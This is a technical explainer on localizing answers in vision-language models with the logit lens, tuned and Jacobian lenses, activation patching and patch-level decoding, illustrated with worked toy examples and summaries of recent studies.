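# Locating where a multimodal model's answer is decided: the logit lens, activation patching, gradient-attention attribution and their pitfalls

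## How a vision-language model reaches an answer, and what "locating" a decision can mean

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Most VLMs combine an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, with a language model, which processes those vectors along with the words of the prompt. Anyone with access to the model can inspect every number it computes, but the numbers are unlabeled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, try to find which layers, input positions and parts of the network determined a given answer. This is called localization.

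In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs pictures of recolored objects from a collection that *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced. For a picture of a blue strawberry, the answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is blue, while the answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is red. Two plausible answers compete in both cases, and researchers can trace that competition.

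### From pixels to a word

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, which consists of an image encoder (CLIP ViT-L), a small connector and a language model (Vicuna). It is an old model by now, but it is simple and many later models keep its layout.

The encoder takes the picture at 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide. It produces one vector for each of the 576 patches, the number *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives for this model. The encoder also mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of blue skin can already contain information about the leaves above it.

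The connector then maps each vector into the space that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a two-layer MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. The output is a visual token, the vector that represents one image patch inside the language model. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the connector, keeping the encoder and language model frozen. Their models still wrote usable captions, which an AI judge scored 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for a fully trained VLM. A language model built for text can evidently process visual tokens without changes to its weights, which is one reason to try interpretability tools designed for text-only models on VLMs.

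A tokenizer splits the question into words and word pieces, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each, as in an ordinary language model. The 576 visual tokens followed by the text tokens form a single sequence, which the model passes through a stack of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied much of the vocabulary for what happens next. They worked on small text-only models, but the language model inside a VLM has the same basic construction, so the terms should carry over. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer never replaces this vector; it adds to it, in two steps:

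state after attention = old state + sum of the attention heads' outputs

new state = state after attention + MLP sublayer's output

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the positions available to it, takes the weighted sum of a projection of their vectors, and adds a further projection of that sum to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP sublayer transforms the vector at each position independently. The blue of patch 300 can therefore affect the word that follows the question only if some head moves that information there, perhaps by way of the token "strawberry". The components that localization studies examine are attention heads, whole attention sublayers and MLP sublayers.

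The model produces its answer at the last input token, the answer position. It normalizes the final state there and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each vocabulary entry. Each product is a logit, the raw score of one possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the model emits a token, and the process repeats for the next one.

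Researchers who study a choice between two answers usually track the logit difference, such as the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "red". Under softmax, the ratio of the two probabilities is *e* raised to that difference, so a lead of 3 makes "blue" about twenty times as probable as "red". Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged. "Blue", "blue" and "blue" with a leading space can be separate vocabulary entries, so researchers must decide which ones to count. The model's answer must also begin with the color for the measurement to work. If it begins with "The strawberry is", the first prediction is for the word "The". Liu, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with the instruction to answer "using a single word or phrase", which helps to put the decision at the answer position.

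Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final state at a position equals the original token vector plus everything the components added there. Apart from the normalization, the logit difference splits in the same way, with one direct contribution per component. Locating a decision is harder than comparing these contributions, because a component can also act indirectly by changing the input to later components. There are also many states to examine: in the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens alone have 18,432, one for each of 576 tokens after each of 32 layers.

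### Where the question can and cannot reach

Language models of this type use a causal mask, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In LLaVA the image comes first, so at every layer the state of a visual token depends only on the image and any text placed before it, such as a standing system prompt. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) describes this order as the usual one in current VLMs and concludes that visual tokens encode only information available from the image.

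Replacing "What color is this strawberry?" with "What color is a strawberry usually?" therefore leaves every visual-token state in LLaVA unchanged in all 32 layers. A researcher who compares the two runs will find no difference at the visual tokens, however important they are to the answer. The runs differ only from the first changed word onward. The language model may still add associations to the visual tokens for the strawberry, including its usual red, but it will add the same ones whatever the question.

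The order of the patches matters too. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) points out that under a plain causal mask, the first patch, in the top left corner, attends to no other patch, while the last attends to all of them. Google's Gemma 3 removes this asymmetry by letting image tokens attend to one another in both directions. The image tokens still cannot attend to a question that follows them, as Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*.

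In some models, image tokens can attend to the question. The VLM described in *PaliGemma* (2024) applies the causal mask only to the answer, so image and question tokens can attend to each other. This was meant to let the image tokens take part in processing the query from the start. T5Gemma 2, which has a separate encoder for the whole prompt, also allows this. In such models, the strawberry's visual tokens can differ between the two questions. Two of the five models that Lietzow and colleagues tested belong to the PaliGemma family, so a general statement about visual tokens in their experiments would have to cover both arrangements.

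### Models that keep the image out of the sequence

The dominant design places visual tokens among the text tokens, but this becomes computationally demanding with long videos or many pictures. In the alternative, cross-attention, the sequence contains only text, and special layers let text positions draw on a separate store of image vectors. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs in detail.

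A current example is MOSS-VL, which the OpenMOSS Team built from the language model Qwen3-8B (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*, 2026). Of its 48 layers, 36 process only text and 12, one in every four, add image information through cross-attention. Qwen3-VL-8B starts from the same language model but puts its visual tokens in the sequence. MOSS-VL produces its first output token 2.8 times sooner than Qwen3-VL-8B, and this speedup rises to 5.1 times as the visual input grows.

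The choice of design changes what a researcher can look for. In LLaVA, patch 300 has its own residual stream, so a researcher can examine what it holds at layer 20. In the standard cross-attention design, the image vectors stay the same from layer to layer, so there is no separate layer-20 state to examine. However, researchers know in advance where the image enters the text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the interaction as explicit and local to specific layers. Experimenters have to adapt their tools to these differences. For *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhong and colleagues studied five VLMs, including one with cross-attention in 8 of its 40 layers, and wrote separate adapters for each model family.

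### Four claims behind one word

Suppose somebody reports that LLaVA's decision for "blue" is located at layer 20. The report could mean any of the following.

- The answer can be read from the state there. A trained classifier, or the model's own output layer, recovers "blue" from the vector.
- Inserting the state is enough to change the answer. Copied into a run with a red strawberry, it makes the model answer "blue".
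- Removing the state destroys the answer. Without it, the model no longer answers "blue".
- Editing there gives reliable control. A change at that place makes the model answer as intended across new pictures and wordings, and leaves other behavior alone.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the second property "sufficient to restore" and the third "necessary to maintain", and warn that neither implies the other. Their guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, is based on text-only models.

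An invented model answers "blue" when its logit difference, "blue" minus "red", is positive. Stored knowledge about strawberries contributes −3 to this difference. Two attention heads, A and B, copy the color from the picture. Each adds a fixed amount if the strawberry is blue and nothing if it is red. The table gives the totals for strong heads, which add 6 each, and weak heads, which add 2 each.

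| Run | Strong heads (+6 each) | Weak heads (+2 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue picture | +9, "blue" | +1, "blue" |
| Red picture | −3, "red" | −3, "red" |
| Red picture, with A's output from the blue run | +3, "blue" | −1, "red" |
| Blue picture, with A removed | +3, "blue" | −1, "red" |

A is sufficient but unnecessary when the heads are strong, because B alone can produce the answer, and necessary but insufficient when they are weak. In both versions, A accounts for exactly half of the gap between the two ordinary runs (6 of 12, or 2 of 4). The verdict changes because the halfway point is on a different side of zero in each version. Heimersheim and Nanda cite text-only models with redundancy like that of the strong heads, in which backup heads become active once an experimenter disables the main ones.

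Whether the color can be read from a head's output is independent of both properties. For example, a third head C could copy the color into a direction of the residual stream that no later component uses and that the unembedding matrix ignores. A classifier could recover "blue" perfectly from C's output, but inserting or removing that output would change nothing. An earlier head D could carry no color information but direct A and B to the strawberry's patches. Removing D would then eliminate the answer "blue", even though no one could have read "blue" from D's output. Copying D's output from the blue run into the red one would have no effect, because D does the same thing in both.

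Control is the most demanding claim. Suppose someone wants the strong-headed model to give a strawberry's usual color. If they switch off A, the model still answers "blue". Forcing A's output to −12 brings the total to −9 and produces "red", but the same setting would push the model away from "blue" when the picture shows a blue car.

Real VLMs show some of these gaps. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on images of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue banana. Simple classifiers could recover the color shown from early layers almost equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". The presence of readable color information in those layers therefore did not guarantee that the model would use it.

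Evidence on control is more mixed. In a text-only model, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where inserting a state restored a fact barely predicted which layer was best for rewriting that fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a close match between the two in one text-only model and a loose one in another. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested models that take text, images and sound. In one of them, adding a "joy" direction at the layer where emotion was easiest to read barely affected the output. Adding it at four earlier layers had about 26 times the effect, though this compares four layers with one. A single earlier layer did about seven times better than the easiest-to-read one, with an uncertainty range that just included zero.

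### What people want the locations for

One use of locating a decision is to diagnose hallucinations, meaning here answers that contradict the picture. A wrong answer alone does not show whether the evidence was missing or unused. If it was missing, the model needs a better image encoder; if it was unused, the model needs to make better use of what the encoder already supplies. On questions about color, material and shape, Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of one LLaVA model's errors and 70.0% of a Qwen model's. Spurious cues can mislead their classifier, so they also give conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which rest on an assumption about how the classifier behaves. This kind of diagnosis mostly requires knowing whether the evidence is readable.

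Repairing a model requires control over its behavior. Liu, Zhong and colleagues scaled down the components they had linked to hallucination and cut the rate at which models reported absent objects by up to 76%, while lowering accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Auditors want to know whether a model reached its verdict for an acceptable reason. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) traces judgments that an input is safe or unsafe back to an image region or a critical word in the prompt, for which the relevant tests are insertion and removal. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of work on text-only language models, found no common benchmark for comparing localization methods, so some groups run several and check whether they identify the same components.

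## The logit lens: reading an unfinished answer

A VLM normally converts only its final layer's state at the answer position into words. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. It needs no training or labeled examples because it uses only parts the model already has.

The researcher runs the model on a picture and a question, takes the residual-stream vector at the answer position after layer *l*, applies the model's final normalization and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix:

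logits after layer *l* = W_U · norm(h_l)

Here h_l is the state after layer *l*, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The reading is the vocabulary ranked by these logits. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied this procedure to their ten VLMs.

The method comes from a blog post by nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*, about the text-only model GPT-2. The early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right part of speech, and the layers after those gave better guesses. After "model with 175", the top word was "million" in some layers and a comma at the end, while the actual text continued with "billion". When a sentence repeated an earlier phrase ending in "plasma", the model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the very last layers.

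### A worked example

An invented model has three layers, three coordinates in its residual stream and three words in its vocabulary. It receives a picture of a blue strawberry and the question "What color is this strawberry?" Its normalization divides the state by its root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the three squared coordinates. The unembedding vectors are (2, 0, 0) for "red", (0, 2, 0) for "blue" and (0, 0, 2) for "fruit", so each word's logit is twice the matching normalized coordinate.

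| After layer | State | Root mean square | "red" | "blue" | "fruit" | Leading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1, 5) | 3 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 | fruit |
| 2 | (7, 1, 5) | 5 | 2.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | red |
| 3 | (7, 17, 5) | 11 | 1.27 | 3.09 | 0.91 | blue |

After layer 2, for instance, the squares are 49, 1 and 25. Their average is 25, so the divisor is 5 and the normalized state is (1.4, 0.2, 1.0). Doubling each number gives the logits. The model may first represent the topic, then the usual color of strawberries and finally the color in the picture, but the table alone does not establish this sequence.

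### Rank, logit difference and crossover

The rank of "blue" goes from 2 to 3 to 1. Ranks are more informative with a real vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so a word in third place is already close to being the answer, but a list of only the first-place words would omit it.

The logit difference, "blue" minus "red", is +1.33 at layer 1, −2.40 at layer 2 and +1.82 at layer 3. It therefore changes by −3.73 at layer 2 and +4.22 at layer 3. Researchers use these changes to find the layers that shift the logit difference most toward one answer.

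The crossover layer is the first layer at which one answer overtakes its rival and then stays ahead. In the example, it is layer 3. "Blue" also leads "red" after layer 1, but that lead doesn't count because it disappears one layer later. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who measured crossovers between the color shown and the usual color, required only that the lead persist at the next layer. This condition is weaker because an answer can meet it and still be behind at the last layer.

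A crossover compares only the two chosen words. After layer 1, "blue" scores higher than "red", but "fruit" scores far higher than both, so the crossover does not mean that "blue" is the model's top prediction at that point.

### Reading a single head

The same projection works for anything that a component adds to the residual stream, including the output of one attention head:

head's direct contribution to the logits = W_U · (head's output) / r

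The divisor r is the root mean square of the final state, which is 11 in the example. Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight at this step, and the projection should include that weight. Normalizing the head's output separately would wrongly make a tiny output look as important as a large one.

Suppose one head in layer 3 adds (1, 12, 20), and the rest of the layer adds (−1, 4, −20). The head's contributions are 0.18 for "red", 2.18 for "blue" and 3.64 for "fruit". Its top word is "fruit", but it also adds 2.0 to the logit difference between "blue" and "red". Ranking the words can therefore suggest a different role for the head than measuring a logit difference does.

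Comparing two runs helps separate these effects. If the question is "What color is a strawberry usually?", the head might add (9, 1, 20) instead. Subtracting this from its output in the first run leaves (−8, 11, 0). With the same divisor, that projects to −1.45 for "red", +2.0 for "blue" and 0 for "fruit". The push toward "fruit" disappears because the head adds it whichever question is asked. Lietzow and colleagues designed their experiments around such pairs of runs.

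*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) applies the logit lens to individual attention heads in a real VLM. It identifies 32 "gaze heads" that bring in information about the shape the model is about to name, and compares the word distributions the lens gives for their outputs by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.95 for questions about one image in two languages, but only 0.50 for questions about two images in one language. The heads' outputs thus depended much more on the picture than on the language of the answer. Copying in these outputs from a run with a different image and language supported this interpretation, since the model then named the other image's shape in the original language in 82% of cases.

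### When the coordinates do not match

The lens assumes that the direction for "blue" at the last layer also means "blue" at layer 10. Nothing in the architecture guarantees this. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the lens would return gibberish. Ordinary models tend not to do this because each layer adds to the existing vector, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and because a common training penalty on large weights encourages many small changes over a few big ones. The strength of this tendency varies between models.

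A mismatch could mislead us in the invented model. Suppose that after layer 2 a large first coordinate means "blue", and layer 3 responds to it by adding 16 to the second coordinate. Every number in the table would stay the same, but "red" would never have been ahead, and the apparent switch from the usual color to the visible one would be only a change of coordinates.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured such failures in text-only models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favored some words regardless of the text. To measure this bias, the researchers averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages for the model's real outputs. At most layers,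 the gap was about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differ by 0.0068 bits.

A word can therefore rank first at a middle layer because the lens is biased toward it there on almost any input. These measurements did not include images, but a VLM's answer position is a text position in the same kind of language model, so we can reasonably expect similar problems. One precaution is to apply the lens to the same layer with control images and check whether the word still ranks first.

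### What normalization does to early states

The third coordinate in the example is 5 after every layer, yet the logit of "fruit" falls from 3.33 to 2.00 to 0.91. It falls because the rest of the state grows and normalization divides the same 5 by a larger number, not because any layer removes anything.

This also distorts the per-layer changes. Layer 3 appears to move the logit difference by 4.22. Dividing all three states by the final root mean square, 11, gives differences of 0.36, −1.09 and 1.82, so layer 3 contributes only 2.91. The rest of the apparent change comes from rescaling. The fixed divisor is better for measuring how much each layer contributed to the final score, while the ordinary lens shows what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer.

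Some work omits the normalization step. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, define the lens as the unembedding matrix times the state. Omitting normalization would change the probabilities in the invented model but not the ranking. In a model with learned weights for each coordinate, the ranking can change too, so readings with and without normalization are not directly comparable.

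### Words, pieces and spellings

The lens can return only single vocabulary entries, and many words are split across several. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, give an example from the VLM Qwen3-VL, where "bicycle" is one token with a leading space but splits into "b" and "icycle" without it. If the model were about to produce the split form, the lens would rank "b" first, and "b" could begin many words.

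A single concept can also appear at several ranks, as different tokens. Huang and Wang showed Qwen3-VL-8B the Canadian flag, asked which country it represented and read the hidden state just before the answer. They used a trained variant of the logit lens, but spelling affects both methods in the same way. "Canada" with a leading space ranked 1st, "Canada" without it 2nd, the Chinese name 3rd and lowercase "canada" with a space 4th. Lowercase "canadian" ranked 37th and the fragment "can" 578th. A researcher who tracked only one of the lower-ranked tokens could wrongly conclude that the hidden state contained little information about the country.

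This has affected results about VLMs. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues considered up to six forms of each color word, including capitalized forms, forms with a leading space and pieces of color codes, and used the highest logit among them. In BLIP-2, this moved the visible color from an average rank of 170 to 2.8 without any change to the model. But taking the maximum has a drawback, because a color with six usable forms has more chances of a high score than a color with two. A fair comparison needs similar sets of spellings for both answers, or at least a check that the crossover still appears with a different set of spellings.

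For concepts that span several tokens, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki apply their training objective to each token and average the results. For a phrase such as "a woman in a blue shirt", they keep "woman", "blue" and "shirt". Averaging avoids reliance on a single token, but if all three words score well, the average does not distinguish a woman in a blue shirt from a woman in blue shoes and a white shirt.

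### Learning a better translation

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues addresses the coordinate problem by training a small translator for each layer while leaving the model itself unchanged:

tuned lens after layer *l* = W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l converts the layer's coordinates into those of the output layer, and the vector b_l adds a constant correction. Training adjusts both so that the reading matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible, whether or not the model's answer is right. Training therefore does not reward the translator for learning facts that the model lacks. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

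On the text-only models tested, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. It also gave a more useful estimate of prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top word stops changing. Examples that a model learns late in training should need more layers, and the tuned lens matched this pattern better on 8 of 11 tasks. On one of them, QQP, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. That negative correlation is a reason to doubt the logit lens as a measure of when a model settles on an answer.

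A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also transferred to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, and worked nearly as well there as a lens trained on Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna as its language model, so a text-trained lens might also work at LLaVA's answer position, although the transfer test used only text.

A tuned lens can also read visual tokens. *VisLens* (2026) trained one to locate small objects, using the model's own final-layer readings of the same tokens as targets. A reading taken before the first language-model layer was already competitive with readings from deeper layers. Early states therefore contain enough information to predict the final-layer readings, though the lens itself may be partly responsible for turning that information into words.

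Training the translator on correct answers instead of model outputs makes this problem worse. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) did this deliberately in a study of text models, and warns that the translator may reveal mechanisms the model does not use.

### A lens that predicts too well

Even the standard tuned lens can report an answer too early. A state may contain clues that imply the answer, and a translator trained to predict the output will learn to use them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using text prompts. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". On a scale where 100 is the last layer, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its rankings. The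 logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but before layer 58 it returned meaningless fragments.

Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces the trained translator with a measured average effect:

Jacobian lens after layer *l* = W_U · norm(J_l h_l)

The matrix J_l measures how a tiny change to the state at layer *l* shifts the final states at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand text sequences. If J_l is set to the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens. On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

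Gurnee and colleagues also assembled six sets of prompts whose known intermediate concepts appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best in all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The tuned lens did worse than both. None of the three gave meaningful readings in roughly the first third of the network. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the logit lens there, but almost entirely through its correction b_l, which is the same for every input.

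The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than the plain logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore good for measuring how early the answer becomes predictable, but a crossover measured with it may come before the layer at which the model has computed the answer.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single position perform only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured advantage comes from including effects on later tokens. The Jacobian lens may therefore help less with the first word of a VLM's answer, where the immediate prediction matters. The review also expects the Jacobian lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives.

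Huang and Wang adapted the Jacobian lens to VLMs, giving image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight so that the numerous image tokens would not dominate the average. They tested 100 visual questions with the relevant evidence in the image, in an added sentence, in both or in neither. Either kind of evidence made the correct word easier to read, and a sentence naming it usually helped more than the picture did. In one question about a skateboarding move, the correct word, "grind", ranked 1st with the picture. It still ranked 9th with a blank image and no added sentence, presumably because it can be guessed from the question alone. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that the model got the word from the picture, unless the rank drops without the picture.

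### From a readable word to a used one

Even a clear lens reading does not establish that later layers use the word, and a state can matter without resembling any word. In the original post, nostalgebraist made a similar point, calling the method a "lens" because it extracts only part of the information.

Testing whether the model uses the information a lens reads requires changing the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues erased the directions that most affected the tuned lens in a small text-only model and measured how the model's output changed. At one layer, the directions' effects on the lens and on the output had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the directions that affected the lens most were mostly important to the model's output too. Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for a known intermediate concept in multi-step questions. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the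 output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction for the same word. Evidently, the logit lens can find the right word even when its direction for that word only roughly matches the one the model uses.

Huang and Wang showed VLMs pictures of flags and asked questions such as which city is the country's capital. They replaced the part of the state associated with Canada with the corresponding part from a run with the Australian flag, to see whether the answer changed from Ottawa to Canberra. These replacements could redirect answers that needed several steps of reasoning, and the effect generally grew as they included more directions for each concept. This is much stronger evidence than a ranking, but it depends on the replacement being a fair test of what the model normally does.

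## The logit lens on image patches: what it shows and what it misses

The logit lens can also be applied to visual tokens, but there is less reason to expect it to work on them. At a text position, training pushes the final state toward the next word. LLaVA's training sets no target word for a visual token, so the token's state could encode that a strawberry is blue without resembling the word "blue". Before applying the lens, it helps to know whether the patches that cover an object hold the information about it at all.

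### Which patches hold the object

Neo, Ong and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024). They chose photographs with a single small instance of an object, covering about 2–4% of the picture, and few other labeled objects. They kept a photograph only if the model identified the object in the original but failed when noise covered the object, which excluded pictures where the model could infer the object from its surroundings. This left 4,318 images.

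They then replaced some visual tokens with an average visual token computed from 50,000 other images, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. They did this for the object's own tokens and, for comparison, for random tokens, the tokens with the highest integrated gradients scores (a gradient-based measure of importance), and "high-norm" tokens. High-norm tokens are background tokens with unusually long vectors, which earlier work had suggested store information about the whole image.

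| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Average number | Descriptions that lost the object | "Is there a…?" answers lost | Open questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| High-norm | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The object's information is therefore mostly in and around its own patches. Adding the adjacent tokens more than doubled the damage, perhaps because the image encoder mixes information between neighboring patches. The high-norm row shows that the object's identity does not depend on those tokens alone, but it involves only three tokens per image, so it is not a fair per-token comparison.

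Most of the LLaVA-1.5 figures for descriptions and yes/no questions are multiples of 1/39 (71.79% is 28 out of 39), so they probably rest on about 40 images rather than 4,318. The same experiment on LLaVA-Phi gave finer-grained percentages, which imply a larger sample, and showed the same pattern. Replacing the object's tokens and the adjacent ones lost 83%, 86% and 96% of the answers, compared with 61%, 27% and 57% when 40 high-gradient tokens were replaced. Both sets of results overstate how much ordinary answers depend on an object's patches, because the filter had removed every picture in which context was enough to produce the answer.

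### Reading the patches as words

Neo and colleagues next applied the logit lens to 170 photographs with larger objects. They checked whether the top word at each of the object's patches was the name of the object's class. At the best layer for each image, the top word matched in 23.7% of these patches on average. The best layer was usually late, around the 26th of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was only 6.5%.

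Picking the best layer separately for each image inflates these numbers. However, counting only the class name as correct lowers them by excluding other good descriptions. For example, one patch on a patterned sweater gave "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", which describes the patch well but is not a class name. It is still surprising that the lens produces any object names, since training never pushed these states toward words.

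Some words the lens decoded were irrelevant to the model's description. In a picture of apples, a few background patches decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the fruit. Neo and colleagues replaced such tokens with the average token, and the description did not change. The lens still showed the numbers after the replacement, so they may be by-products of the language model's processing rather than information from those patches.

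To see how object information reaches the answer, the researchers blocked attention from the answer position to chosen tokens, in windows of about ten layers, on 100 hand-picked questions such as "What is on the bed?". Blocking attention to the object's tokens and the tokens adjacent to them had no effect in layers 1–10 but cut performance to 82% of its normal level in layers 15–24. Blocking it in every layer cut performance to 67%. The answer position therefore gets some object information directly from the object's patches in the middle-to-late layers. But two thirds of the performance remained after the complete block, so much of the information must also travel by other routes, perhaps through the words of the question.

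They also tested a suggestion by Basu and colleagues (2024) that the model first collects image information in the last row of visual tokens. Blocking attention from the other visual tokens to that row changed nothing, so LLaVA-1.5 does not need this step, at least for identifying objects.

### Comparing patches with words in context

The low percentages could mean that most patches carry nothing a word could describe, or that patches shouldn't be compared with the output vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues argue for the second explanation. Their method, LatentLens, compares a visual token with the internal states of words in real sentences.

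They ran 2.99 million image captions through the language model as plain text and stored the words' states at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry. For a given visual token, they look up the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to it, from any of those layers, and return the matching words with their captions. A patch of a tall building might match "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. The caption makes clear that the word means floors rather than tales, which a vocabulary entry alone could not do.

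The comparison covered nine VLMs that the researchers assembled from three language models and three image encoders, plus six existing VLMs. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with comparison to the language model's input embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. A tuned lens did no better than the logit lens.

GPT-5 judged which tokens were interpretable. It saw the image with a box around the patch and its eight neighbors, along with the top five words from one of the methods. A token passed if at least one word fitted something in the box, was conceptually related to it, or described something elsewhere in the image. On 1,020 cases that the researchers also labeled by hand, GPT-5's agreement with them was good but not close to perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Because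 the rule is lenient, LatentLens's 68% is not the share of patches it names correctly. The gap between the methods is more informative, since GPT-5 applied the same rule to all three.

The averages also hide large differences between models, so a negative logit-lens result in one model is weak evidence about another. In the models built on OLMo-7B, the logit lens made 60–80% of tokens interpretable at layers 24 and 30. In three of the nine assembled models, it improved little, even in late layers. LatentLens reached 55–62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B but only 33–35% in two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

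LatentLens can also mislead. A patch may match the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks, but the match is weak evidence that the tower in the image is stone or that its clocks are gold. The judge saw only the matching words, not the full captions, so the 68% does not measure whether such details are correct. Krojer and colleagues also did not study whether the words LatentLens finds affect the model's answers.

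An earlier method, from *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan et al., 2025), also uses in-context states but needs no stored captions. It averages the middle-layer states of the answer the model has just generated and uses that average to reduce hallucinations in visual question answering.

### Why a blank reading is not evidence of absence

The lens can miss information that the model uses. We can show this by adding a fourth coordinate to each state in the three-word model from the previous section. This coordinate is +3 for a blue patch and −3 for a red one, and the unembedding matrix ignores it. If the two patches' other coordinates are equal, the lens gives identical readings for both. A later attention head can still copy the fourth coordinate into the second coordinate at the answer position, where the unembedding matrix turns it into a score for "blue".

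Something similar seems to happen in real VLMs. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the language model are usually most similar to word states from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than its first layers. The output vocabulary is a poor match for these mid-layer representations.

A second problem is that the end of a language model is built to predict the next word rather than describe the current one. Krojer and colleagues showed a VLM an image containing written words. On a patch where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. So a logit lens reading of a visual token can be a guess about what follows it.

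Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, report a more extreme case. At layers 26–28, patches often decoded to commas, articles and prepositions. The researchers found the top principal components of caption-word vectors, which are the directions in which those vectors vary most, and removed them from the visual tokens. The top words for the same patches then became "bench", "doorway", "deck" and "refrigerator". They show only eleven patches from four pictures, but in a broader test, a linear classifier for 80 kinds of object also did better at every layer after the removal.

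Saini and colleagues conclude that a bias toward common language patterns overshadows visual detail. Removing the shared text component also reduced hallucination. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture fell from 10.4% to 8.2%, with no loss of real objects, so that component does seem to affect what the model writes. But "overwrites" is too strong a word for what happens in the patches. If subtracting a few directions brings back "refrigerator", the information was still there, ranked below the comma.

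### Catching hallucinated objects

If patches that show an object tend to decode to its name, an object that the model mentions but no patch decodes to may be a hallucination. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, turned this into a score. An object's "internal confidence" is the highest lens probability of its name, such as "chair", across all visual tokens and layers. In 5,000 images, this score was higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones. Using it to detect hallucinations raised mean average precision, which measures how well a score ranks true cases above false ones, by 22% in one VLM and 47% in another.

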